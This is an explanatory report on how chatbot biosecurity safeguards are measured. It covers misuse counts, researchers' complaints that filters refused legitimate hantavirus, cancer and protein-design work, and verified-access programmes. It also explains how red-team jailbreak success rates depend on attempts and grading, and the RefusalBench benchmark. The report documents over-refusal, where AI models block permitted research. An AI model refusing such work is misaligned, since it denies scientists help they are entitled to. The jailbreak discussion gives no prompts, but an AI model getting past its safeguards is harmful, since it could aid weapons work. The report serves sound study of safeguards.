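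Both companies can count only the cases they detect. Anthropic built its biology filter to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let most of the toxin research through. Some traffic in the first case also passed through services that keep no record of conversations, so investigators cannot search it later. Once a user switches to another company's model, the original company can no longer see their requests.

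### Why more reported cases may not mean more misuse

The number of cases a company reports depends on at least three things:

*R = N × m × d*

Here *N* is the number of users, *m* is the share who misuse the chatbot, and *d* is the share of those misusers the company detects. The invented figures below show how different changes can produce the same rise.

| | Users | Misusers per million | Share detected | Reported cases |
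|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 2 | 50% | 100 |
| More misuse | 100 million | 4 | 50% | 200 |
| More users | 200 million | 2 | 50% | 200 |
| Better detection | 100 million | 2 | 100% | 200 |
| Less misuse, more users, better detection | 200 million | 1.5 | 80% | 240 |

In the last row, reported cases more than double even though each user is less likely to misuse the chatbot than before. A low count can be a worse sign than a high one, because a company that stopped looking for misuse would report no cases.

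Detection bias may affect the ChatGPT figures. The Next Web writes that users "began asking" about poisons and biological weapons after the 2025 upgrade. People may have asked more because the answers had improved. But OpenAI activated extra safeguards when it released GPT-5, and if those included closer monitoring, reviewers would have found more such conversations even if users' behaviour had not changed. The Journal's total is consistent with both explanations.

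The number of published cases also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic believes that no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons, so the rise from no published cases to five reflects a decision to disclose them and isn't evidence of a trend. Databases built from news stories also depend on press coverage and on how they group cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, the same monitor's entry on the ChatGPT users, counts all of them as one "incident", and the monitor would have counted none if no journalist had written about them.

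The formula also leaves out false alarms. At the starting point in the table, the company catches 100 misusers, but if its monitoring also wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless users, it would flag about 1,000 of them. Human reviewers would clear many of these users, but in dual-use biology the reviewers face the same uncertainty about intent that Anthropic described.

Developers could estimate some of these quantities. They could estimate *d*, at least for misuse that resembles their tests, by planting test conversations in their own traffic and counting how many the monitoring catches. They could also have people read a random sample of conversations, flagged or not, but the sample would have to be very large if only two users in a million are misusers.

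### Who can check the companies' accounts

Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis behind either disclosure. The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources and OpenAI's replies, and Anthropic's report includes only the cases and details the company selected. Both companies have reasons to withhold the conversations, which may contain dangerous information and users' private data.

Anthropic also has a stake in how people read its cases. It concludes that developers can safely offer advanced biological help only through programmes for trusted users, and it already runs one. That stake doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, objected that the public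 was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as Common Dreams reported.

Casar wants legislation, but a narrower step would address the problem of evidence. A company could give independent reviewers confidential access to a random sample of its biology conversations, including those its monitoring had passed as harmless. The reviewers could then publish rates without any of the text. They could also count the legitimate scientists whom the monitoring had blocked or banned by mistake, a number missing from both disclosures.

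## Researchers' reports of legitimate work being refused

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic counted the legitimate scientists it had blocked, so much of what the public knows about these scientists comes from their own complaints. The table traces each of five complaints from 2026 to its earliest known source.

| Complaint | Earliest known source | Model and access path | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
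| Hantavirus vaccine question flagged (May) | The user's own forum post | Claude Opus 4.7, chat app | Yes, for the same user and for another |
| Government disease researchers blocked during a hantavirus outbreak | News report that names no researcher | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cancer questions flagged (June) | An immunologist's post on X | Claude Fable 5, path not stated | Yes, in a reporter's test and in a study |
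| The word "hello" flagged (June) | A disease modeller's bug report | Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | Yes, in nearly every session |
| "Frustration" with AI for bioengineering (May) | Quotation in a company's blog post | Not stated | Daily, by the speaker's account |

### The hantavirus questions

Hantavirus was in the news in May because of an outbreak on a Dutch cruise ship, which CIDRAP covered in *International public health response helped contain Andes hantavirus outbreak*. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, an anonymous user, pell, reported asking Claude how it would develop a vaccine against the virus. The app paused the chat and offered to continue with an older model. According to the app's notice, the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats".

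pell tried again in a new session. Claude answered questions about the virus itself, but the app paused the chat as soon as pell asked about developing a vaccine. Another user got the same result with a question that named the Andes virus. A third had asked a different model, Sonnet 4.6, to predict the spread of hantavirus in the United States, and the app paused that chat too.

The two retries are better evidence than the first pause. Because pell posted in response to the first pause, readers would have heard about it however rare such pauses were. If the filter stopped questions like this only one time in five, both retries would fail only 4% of the time. That calculation slightly overstates the evidence for the complaint, because a reader whose retry succeeded might not have replied.

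Other people could check the report because a harmless question is safe to publish in full, unlike the prompts behind the Times transcripts, which Dance had to withhold. But nothing identifies the posters as researchers. One reader defended the filter, arguing that nobody could tell an amateur disease researcher from a would-be bioterrorist without an interview.

The claim about government researchers has much less evidence to support it. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The claim apparently comes from The Wall Street Journal. The Next Web does not name a researcher or model version, or say how many requests were blocked, and no public statement from the CDC or Anthropic appears to confirm the claim. The forum posts make it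 plausible, since they show Claude's filters stopping hantavirus questions, but CDC staff may have accessed Claude differently and may have asked for more sensitive information than pell did.

### How a complaint about cancer became a measurement

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote on X that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the post, which gives neither a full prompt nor the number of attempts. A reporter then asked about types of cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads, and the questions made the app switch to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

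Medical researchers were already counting how often this happened. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June on 500 questions from a collection of health questions that people type into search engines. The filter sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8, including 88.9% of the oncology questions and 90% of those containing the word "cancer". Unutmaz had therefore exaggerated only slightly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 diverted questions.

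Adiniaev and colleagues asked each question only once, so they could not measure how often the same question would be blocked on a retry. They also took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which favours questions that open with words like "Are" and "Can" and may have skewed the mix of subjects.

Anthropic had said that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right, because most people do not use Claude for biology. Suppose that 8% of sessions concern health or biology, and the filter interrupts half of those and no others. It would interrupt 4% of all sessions, but a doctor who asks only medical questions would be interrupted in about half of their sessions.

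The best-documented complaint comes from Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. In a bug report that Claburn quotes, he wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, silently switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at the start of "essentially every session" on his account. In one session, he had typed only "hello!" with no files open.

An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests that most users did not have Famulare's problem. The tester put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The filter blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, so something about Famulare's account or setup probably triggered it in his case. In biology, the test supports the other complaints. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural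 selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 virology questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The gap between school biology and virology could be partly chance, with only 15 questions per subject, but the filter was clearly not limited to advanced work.

### Errors and policies

These results describe Fable 5 in its first days. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter on rewritten rules that described harmless uses in more detail, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. If the same reduction applied to the health questions in the June study, the filter would still divert about 7% of them.

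The update did not help professional biologists much. Anthropic chose to keep blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, and wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Blocking a patient's question about cancer is an error by Anthropic's own standards, but blocking a virologist's request is usually deliberate policy, so making the filter more accurate will not end those refusals.

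Patrick Boyle's complaint probably belongs to the second kind. He works at American Wetware, which helped build the *BioSecBench-Refusal* benchmark. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, he describes using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as a daily "frustration". LatchBio, a partner in the benchmark, does not say where the remark first appeared. Boyle mentions no model, task or access path, so nobody can test his complaint as it stands. He also has a stake in the subject because he helped create a test of it, though he may have done so because he kept having the problem.

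### What scientists' complaints add to tests of harmful answers

A test made up only of dangerous requests cannot detect over-refusal. Fable 5 at its launch might have scored very well on such a test while diverting nearly nine in ten questions about cancer. Benchmarks such as *RefusalBench* and *BioTIER* can detect over-refusal, but only on the requests their designers thought to include, and few designers would think to include a simple greeting such as "hello".

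Complaints also show how refusals affect researchers' work. After a silent switch to a weaker model, a scientist could unknowingly rely on worse answers. In the anonymous test, also run in Claude Code, a block instead produced an error message that could halt a larger automated job. A score that records only "refused" does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Claburn cites estimates of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If the filters wrongly stopped 1% of them, at least 180,000 people would be affected, and they could fill a forum with complaints even if most users never noticed the filters. Complaints could also make the problem look smaller than it is, because scientists who have given up on a chatbot may stop complaining.

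### Access for verified researchers

Both companies' main remedy for professionals is to check who is asking and relax the safeguards for those they approve, so the same model can answer one scientist and refuse another.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards more permissive for biology |
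| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind, Discovery tier | Organisations with a business agreement | A life sciences model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring than the Research tier |
| GPT-Rosalind, Research tier | Organisations that pass a further review | Stronger life sciences models for frontier work |
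| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind without access through the developer interface |

Anthropic has also made exceptions for individual projects. In 2026, it told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology filters "may be eligible for exemptions".

OpenAI mainly checks organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation also confirms on the form that it has controls against misuse by its own staff, including a named person responsible for those controls. It may use the access only for the activities in its approved application, and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

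An organisation approved to use GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life sciences research, must also decide which of its staff may use it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that one laboratory's approval does not cover everyone with an email address at the same university. Teams working on defences against outbreaks can apply to use the model free of charge through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

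Approved users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which covers select institutions, allows more detailed answers to dual-use requests but blocks help with weapons. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, including work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.

### Why checking the person can help

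The wording of a dual-use request often reveals little about its purpose, so a better filter can only do so much. Verification adds information that the text lacks. Suppose answering an honest researcher brings a benefit *b*, answering an attacker causes an expected harm *H*, and *q* is the probability that the person asking is an attacker. Answering does more good than harm on average if

*q / (1 − q) < b / H*

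If helping an attacker does a million times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, a chatbot should answer only when the odds that the user is an attacker are below one in a million. If those odds are 1 in 100,000 among the general public, the chatbot should refuse, even though almost everyone who asks is honest.

Now suppose honest users and attackers are equally likely to apply to a verification programme, which approves 90% of honest applicants and 1% of attackers. The odds that an approved user is an attacker fall to about 1 in 9 million, and answering becomes the better choice. These figures are invented, but they show how a developer could reasonably give two people different answers to the same question.

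### Delay, exclusion and weak checks

Researchers have had to wait for these programmes. In June Anthropic was giving selected biologists access, but in August it was still blocking life science research in its most capable model and promising a programme for scientists "soon", according to its article *Claude accelerates protein design*. In the same article the company presented protein designs it had made with its own Mythos and Opus models. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to US business customers in April and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A delay of months matters most in an outbreak, when a team that had never needed special access may need it within days.

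Many people with good reasons to ask about biology do not qualify for an exception, because patients, independent researchers and curious members of the public have no institution to vouch for them. A university laboratory outside the United States cannot use the academic plan, and a US laboratory that does use it cannot connect GPT-Rosalind to its own software through the developer interface. Small organisations may also struggle to meet the staffing and security conditions. People without an exception remain subject to OpenAI's standard safeguards, which the company acknowledges "can create high friction for some researchers".

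The checks may also be too weak. Applicants supply much of the information, and a signed statement mainly gives OpenAI grounds to act if it later turns out to be false. If attackers passed 30% of the time instead of 1%, the odds in the example would be about 1 in 300,000, and the chatbot should still refuse. All five of Anthropic's misuse cases involved working scientists, and McPhillips reports that the users had tried to hide the purpose of their research, which would not have been revealed by confirming that they had a real laboratory address.

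Those cases also partly support verification, because the users had reached Claude covertly from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. They would have had to name or invent an institution to apply. Verification is therefore likely to work better against outsiders who pose as scientists than against scientists whose institutions have a hidden purpose, whether or not the scientists know about it.

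## Red-team tests and what an attack success rate measures

A chatbot that refuses to answer patients' questions about cancer may still help someone who is trying to bypass its safeguards. Red-teamers test the safeguards by trying to bypass them. The public usually hears their results as a single percentage, the attack success rate, which depends heavily on how they ran the test.

### Who sets the tasks and who grades the answers

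Red-team tests take three main forms.

| | Open-ended probing | Structured test | Government test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the tasks** | The expert, during the conversation | The researchers, in advance | The government institute |
| **Access** | Often an unreleased version, sometimes without safeguards | Usually the public app or the developer interface | Early access, if the developer agrees |
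| **Who grades** | Usually the same expert | Experts, a judge model or both, following a fixed rule | The institute |
| **What the public sees** | Little, or selected examples | Rates, but rarely the prompts | Mostly summaries |

Open-ended probing is best at finding problems that nobody predicted. David Relman did this kind of testing confidentially for an AI company. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such work an "existence proof" because it produces real examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common such behaviour is. They do not object to it, but they criticise studies that turn red-team results into rates and use those rates to rank models.

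In a structured test, every model faces the same tasks, which makes a fair comparison possible. Expert graders can also judge whether an answer is correct, which a judge model may get wrong in specialised biology. But experts grade slowly, and a fixed list of tasks misses any weakness its writers did not think of.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for the government since November 2023. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30, sharing the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI can reach its own conclusions, but developers cooperate voluntarily, so it depends on them for early access. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model over fears about hacking, and AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for testing, according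 to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### Why the number of attempts matters

Many researchers calculate an attack success rate over questions rather than attempts. They ask the model each prohibited question several times and count the question as a success if any attempt works.

Repeated attempts raise the attack success rate, just as they raise the odds of getting one alarming transcript. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Two laboratories testing the same model on the same questions could therefore correctly report 5% and 40%, if the first scores single attempts and the second counts any success in ten.

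Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attack methods. The first scored 89% and the second 31% against the same model, but the first made 392 attempts at each question and the second made only one. With 392 attempts, a method that works only 1% of the time would score 98%.

The 40% figure also assumes that every question is equally likely to get through. Real models refuse some questions much more reliably than others, as in this invented example:

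| | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A:** 5% chance of answering any question | 5% | 40% |
| **Model B:** always answers 10 questions in 100, never the rest | 10% | 10% |

Model A would look safer than Model B to a tester who made one attempt per question, but less safe to one who made ten. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar, measured reversal between two attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than the other with a single attempt but a higher rate with 15.

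To predict such changes, Feng and colleagues give each question its own chance of success. The share of questions that the model has still not answered after a large number of attempts *n* is then roughly

*c × n^(−α)*

where the researchers estimate *c* and *α* from a smaller test. If *α* is 0.4 and half the questions hold out after 100 attempts, about 20% will hold out after 1,000. If every question were equally vulnerable, only about 0.1% would. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per question to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

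An attack success rate usually leaves out detection. Testers can usually fail as often as they like, whereas a real user may lose their account. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that OpenAI's research suggests making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would take weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives the company time to notice. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 20% chance of a ban. Someone with a 5% chance of success per attempt would then have only a 21% chance of succeeding before being banned, however many times they were willing to try. Opening new accounts would improve their odds.

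### Skill, tasks and grading

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is safe or that the tester was unskilled. AISI found that jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, became harder to find over two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A test that reuses old methods may therefore show steady improvement even if specialists can still jailbreak the model.

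The choice of questions matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten questions about politics from an earlier study, which had reported a success rate above 80% and treated this as a breach of OpenAI's rules. Only one clearly called for a refusal, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A biology test with many textbook questions would exaggerate the danger in the same way.

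The grader then has to decide how much help counts as a success. A strict grader might require a complete and correct answer, while a lenient one might count any relevant detail. Graders also make mistakes, and these change the reported rate:

*reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)*

Here *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes the grader recognises, and *f* is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

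False alarms distort the measured rate most when real failures are rare. If a model fails 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of those failures but wrongly flags 5% of the other replies, the reported rate will be almost 6%, and most of the reported failures will be grading errors.

### Cisco's test of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from five developers for the technology company Cisco and reported attack success rates from 8% to 88% in extended conversations. The test covered harms in general, including hate speech and profanity, and the text of the report gives no figure for biology, but The Next Web presented the range as a result about biological weapons. Most models faced only five attacks in each category, so their scores in each category could change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

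The ranking also depended on whether the testers sent single prompts or held a conversation:

| Attack success rate | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Nova 2 Lite did much worse than GPT-5.4 on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversations. For Grok, one setting that a customer might never notice was associated with a difference of 45 percentage points.

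Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that finished products add. Since filters produced most of the biology refusals that Wintermute and colleagues recorded, their success rates are a poor guide to what customers would receive in biology. Conley and Chang do not report how often their graders were wrong. Their margins of error are probably too narrow, because Conley and Chang treat each model's roughly 470 attacks as independent trials. The attacks came from only about 100 conversations, and attacks within one conversation are likely to succeed or fail together.

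### NBC News's test of OpenAI models

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports attack success rates of 49% for GPT-5-mini, 93% for o4-mini and 97% for two downloadable OpenAI models. GPT-5, then the flagship, refused in all 20 tests. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that failed 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20. ChatGPT moved users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini when they reached a usage limit, so the same user could face stronger or weaker safeguards on the same day.

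NBC tried the same method on the latest models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and all of them declined. This is weak evidence that they were safer than OpenAI's models, because a different method might have worked on Claude and failed on ChatGPT. Comparing the developers would require knowing how many times NBC tried each rival. Comparing them on biology would also require a separate success rate for the biology questions, because NBC asked about chemical and nuclear weapons too.

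Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten answers about biological weapons from one of the downloadable models. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. A grader who required workable instructions might have counted few of the ten answers as successes.

### Mindgard's finding on Kimi

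In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard got two Kimi models, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, to give advice on making biological weapons, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of BBC reporting. The article doesn't include a success rate, the number of attempts, an expert assessment of the advice, or results for other developers' models.

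Moonshot replied that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. Both accounts could be true if Mindgard made enough attempts. Without knowing how many it made, nobody can tell whether Kimi is unusually weak or whether Mindgard would have had the same success with ChatGPT.

Anyone can download Kimi, so its behaviour also depends on who runs it. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with a provider filter and reasoning switched on, and on a different host with neither. The results differed enough that Agarwal considered single scores too unstable to guide policy. Because several settings changed at once, the audit cannot show how much of the difference came from the filter.

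### What government testers have found

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of prohibited request) for every system it had tested. Transformer also reports that safeguards had improved significantly over two years and that protection varied widely, usually because some companies had put more effort into it. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Automation could make such tests easier to repeat and less dependent on the tester's skill.

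The time a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak is a better basis for comparing safeguards than whether one exists, since finding one might take ten minutes on one system and ten days on another. In AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from minutes to several hours between two models released about six months apart, roughly a 40-fold increase. Two models are too few to rank developers, but the same measurement on more models could make a ranking possible.

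In October 2026 AISI published a study of leaving hazardous data out of the training material for protein models, a safeguard that does not rely on refusals. AISI found this effective and selective, but someone who downloads the model might undo it with further training. That is a serious limitation for open models, because their developers cannot enforce a filter on a copy running on someone else's computer.

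AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3 together shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers hacking, not biology. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the US models in the comparison had their system-level safeguards switched off, unlike the public versions. This is a reasonable way to compare what models can do, but not the protection that customers get. Most of AISI's other 2026 posts about named models also concern hacking, so they are little help in comparing developers on biology.

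### What confidentiality protects and what it hides

NBC withheld its prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several models. Publishing it would have let anyone repeat the test, including people who wanted the answers. Telling only the developer is safer but does not always work. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked for comment.

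Secrecy also makes bad tests harder to detect. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that the political questions were a poor test only because they could read them. Readers of Cisco's report cannot check its prompts this way, and NBC's article gives only general descriptions of the answers.

Testers could publish most of what a comparison requires without helping an attacker. They could name the exact model version, the access path and the active filters, and give the number of questions and attempts. They could also publish the grading rule, the grader's error rate for each model, and the full count of successes and failures. The questions could stay secret if a second institution repeated the test in private and published its own rates. AISI and CAISI have worked together in this way on hacking, and a joint test of biological safeguards would let outsiders see whether two sets of testers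 reached the same result.

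## RefusalBench: the same task asked about safer and riskier proteins

Red-team tests measure how well a chatbot's safeguards withstand people trying to get round them. Most biologists simply ask for the help they need, and a benchmark of such requests can show how often a chatbot refuses them. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran one such benchmark, *RefusalBench*, on 19 models. They requested the same protein-design tasks for safer and riskier target proteins to test whether each model refused more often as the risk rose.

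### How the test works

The benchmark contains 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set differ only in the target protein. For example, a request for a binder to the tumour protein EGFR would count as benign, and a request for a binder to a cobra toxin would count as dual-use.

| Tier | Proteins in it |
|---|---|
| **Benign** | Human proteins with no regulatory warning attached |
| **Borderline** | Riskier proteins, such as those from organisms that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment |
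| **Dual-use** | Proteins from organisms on the US select agent list or at the highest containment level, and proteins that a public database labels as toxins |

The paper is inconsistent about organisms at level 3. When Weidener and colleagues explain how they chose an extra set of prompts, they count these organisms as dual-use, along with any on the export-control list of the Australia Group, an association of countries.

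The tasks cover eight kinds of work, including predicting a protein's structure and making it more stable. Before the test, the team confirmed that prompts in the three tiers were about equally long and that no tier had technical vocabulary of its own. Differences between tiers should therefore come from the protein and its source.

Each model received every prompt five times, with one neutral system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). For 18 of the models, three judge models from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21 sorted the replies into five classes, and each reply got the label that most judges chose. The three judges each chose a different label for only 2% of replies, and in nearly all of those cases they disagreed about the kind of refusal, not whether the model had refused.

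The team also wrote 15 separate prompts that any model should refuse. These prompts openly ask for practical help with something harmful and, unlike the dual-use prompts, give no medical, defensive or other research purpose. The team scored the responses by searching the first 600 characters for refusal phrases instead of using judges.

### Refusals by tier

The table gives strict refusals. For the three tiers, these are replies that declined outright or redirected the user to something else.

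| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | 15 clear-cut prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
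| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Of these models, Grok 4.20 had the refusal rate that rose most clearly from tier to tier. Kimi K2.6 refused almost every request. Mistral Large 3 refused almost none, even among the clear-cut prompts, where it refused once in 75 replies. GPT-5.5 refused benign requests slightly more often than borderline ones, so something other than the protein's risk must have caused many of its refusals.

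GPT-5.4 Mini has the strangest results, refusing dual-use prompts four times as often as openly harmful ones. The change of scoring method may explain part of this. The judges classed 14.9% of its dual-use replies as redirections, which often contain no stock phrase, so the phrase search probably missed similar replies to the clear-cut prompts. In the team's comparison on 150 prompts, the search missed four hedged refusals that the judges caught.

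Refusal rates also depended on the kind of task, especially for Claude. For harmless human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure, 33.9% of requests to design a binder, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and every request to make a protein more stable. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the tasks beforehand by how directly someone could act on the answer, and refusals broadly followed that ranking. They report a rank correlation of 0.976, but the correlation calculated from their published rates is 0.88, which is still strong.

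Such refusal rates compound in automated research, where one refusal can end a job. Suppose a researcher's software asks Claude to predict a human protein's structure, design a binder for it and then design a sequence. Claude refused the sequence-design task 48.3% of the time. If the refusals were independent, the software would get through all three steps 31% of the time (0.899 × 0.661 × 0.517).

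### Youden's J

A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises danger or that it refuses indiscriminately. To separate the two, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

*J = D − B*

Here *D* is the share of dual-use prompts the model refused and *B* is the share of benign prompts it refused. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would score 1. A model that refused everything or nothing would score 0. A negative score means the model refused a larger share of the benign prompts than of the dual-use ones.

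Grok 4.20 has the highest *J* in the test, 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234. Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts but scores only 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038.

Grok's lead over the older Claude models is uncertain because each tier has only 47 prompts. Repeating them five times adds little information if a model nearly always gives the same reply. If each prompt counts once, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.12 for Grok's score and 0.13 for Opus 4.6's score of 0.667, so chance could explain the gap between them, but not the gap between Grok and Kimi.

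J also gives both kinds of error the same weight. Opus 4.6 refused 30.3 percentage points more of the benign prompts than Grok, while Grok let through 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and Opus 4.6 let through none. If benign and dual-use requests were equally common, a developer should prefer Opus 4.6's behaviour if it considers letting through a dual-use request more than 1.7 times as bad as refusing a benign one. If benign requests were 100 times as common, the threshold would be about 166 times.

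Anthropic puts a high weight on missed requests. It wrote that the filters on its later model Fable 5 include a "safety margin" of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. A low J can therefore result from a deliberate choice as well as from poor discrimination. However, no weighting favours Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.6 on these prompts, since both refused every dual-use request and Opus 4.7 refused far more of the benign ones.

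### Two versions of the same score

*RefusalBench* has a second version of J, which replaces the dual-use tier with the 15 clear-cut prompts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main version gives 0.170 − 0.038 = 0.132, and the second gives 0.960 − 0.038 = 0.922. The scores differ only because the second version changes which prompts Gemini was supposed to refuse.

| Model | J with the dual-use tier | J with the 15 clear-cut prompts |
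|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.064 | 0.889 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The paper uses the dual-use version for its main analysis, but the public leaderboard ranks models by the clear-cut version, which is labeled there as the paper's headline metric. Gemini ranks eighth of 19 in the paper and third of 22 on the leaderboard, which includes three models added later. GPT-5.4 Mini falls from fifth to nineteenth. Quoting "the *RefusalBench* score" without naming the version could therefore give very different impressions of Gemini.

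The clear-cut version tests whether a model recognises an openly harmful request while still helping with harmless ones, which is the least that most people would expect of it. But the clear-cut prompts differ from the benign ones in wording and stated purpose as well as in the protein, so this version loses the matched design that is the benchmark's best feature. The dual-use version keeps that design and is harder to do well on, but it assumes that a model should refuse its dual-use prompts, which describe legitimate research.

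### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8

RefusalBench gave the same prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 matched replies, with J scores of 0.671 and 0.667. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, 21 of them benign and two borderline. No prompt changed in the other direction, and J fell by 65%.

Users also reported that the updated filter on Opus 4.7 flagged tasks in computational structural biology, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The benchmark counts how often this happened on a fixed set of requests.

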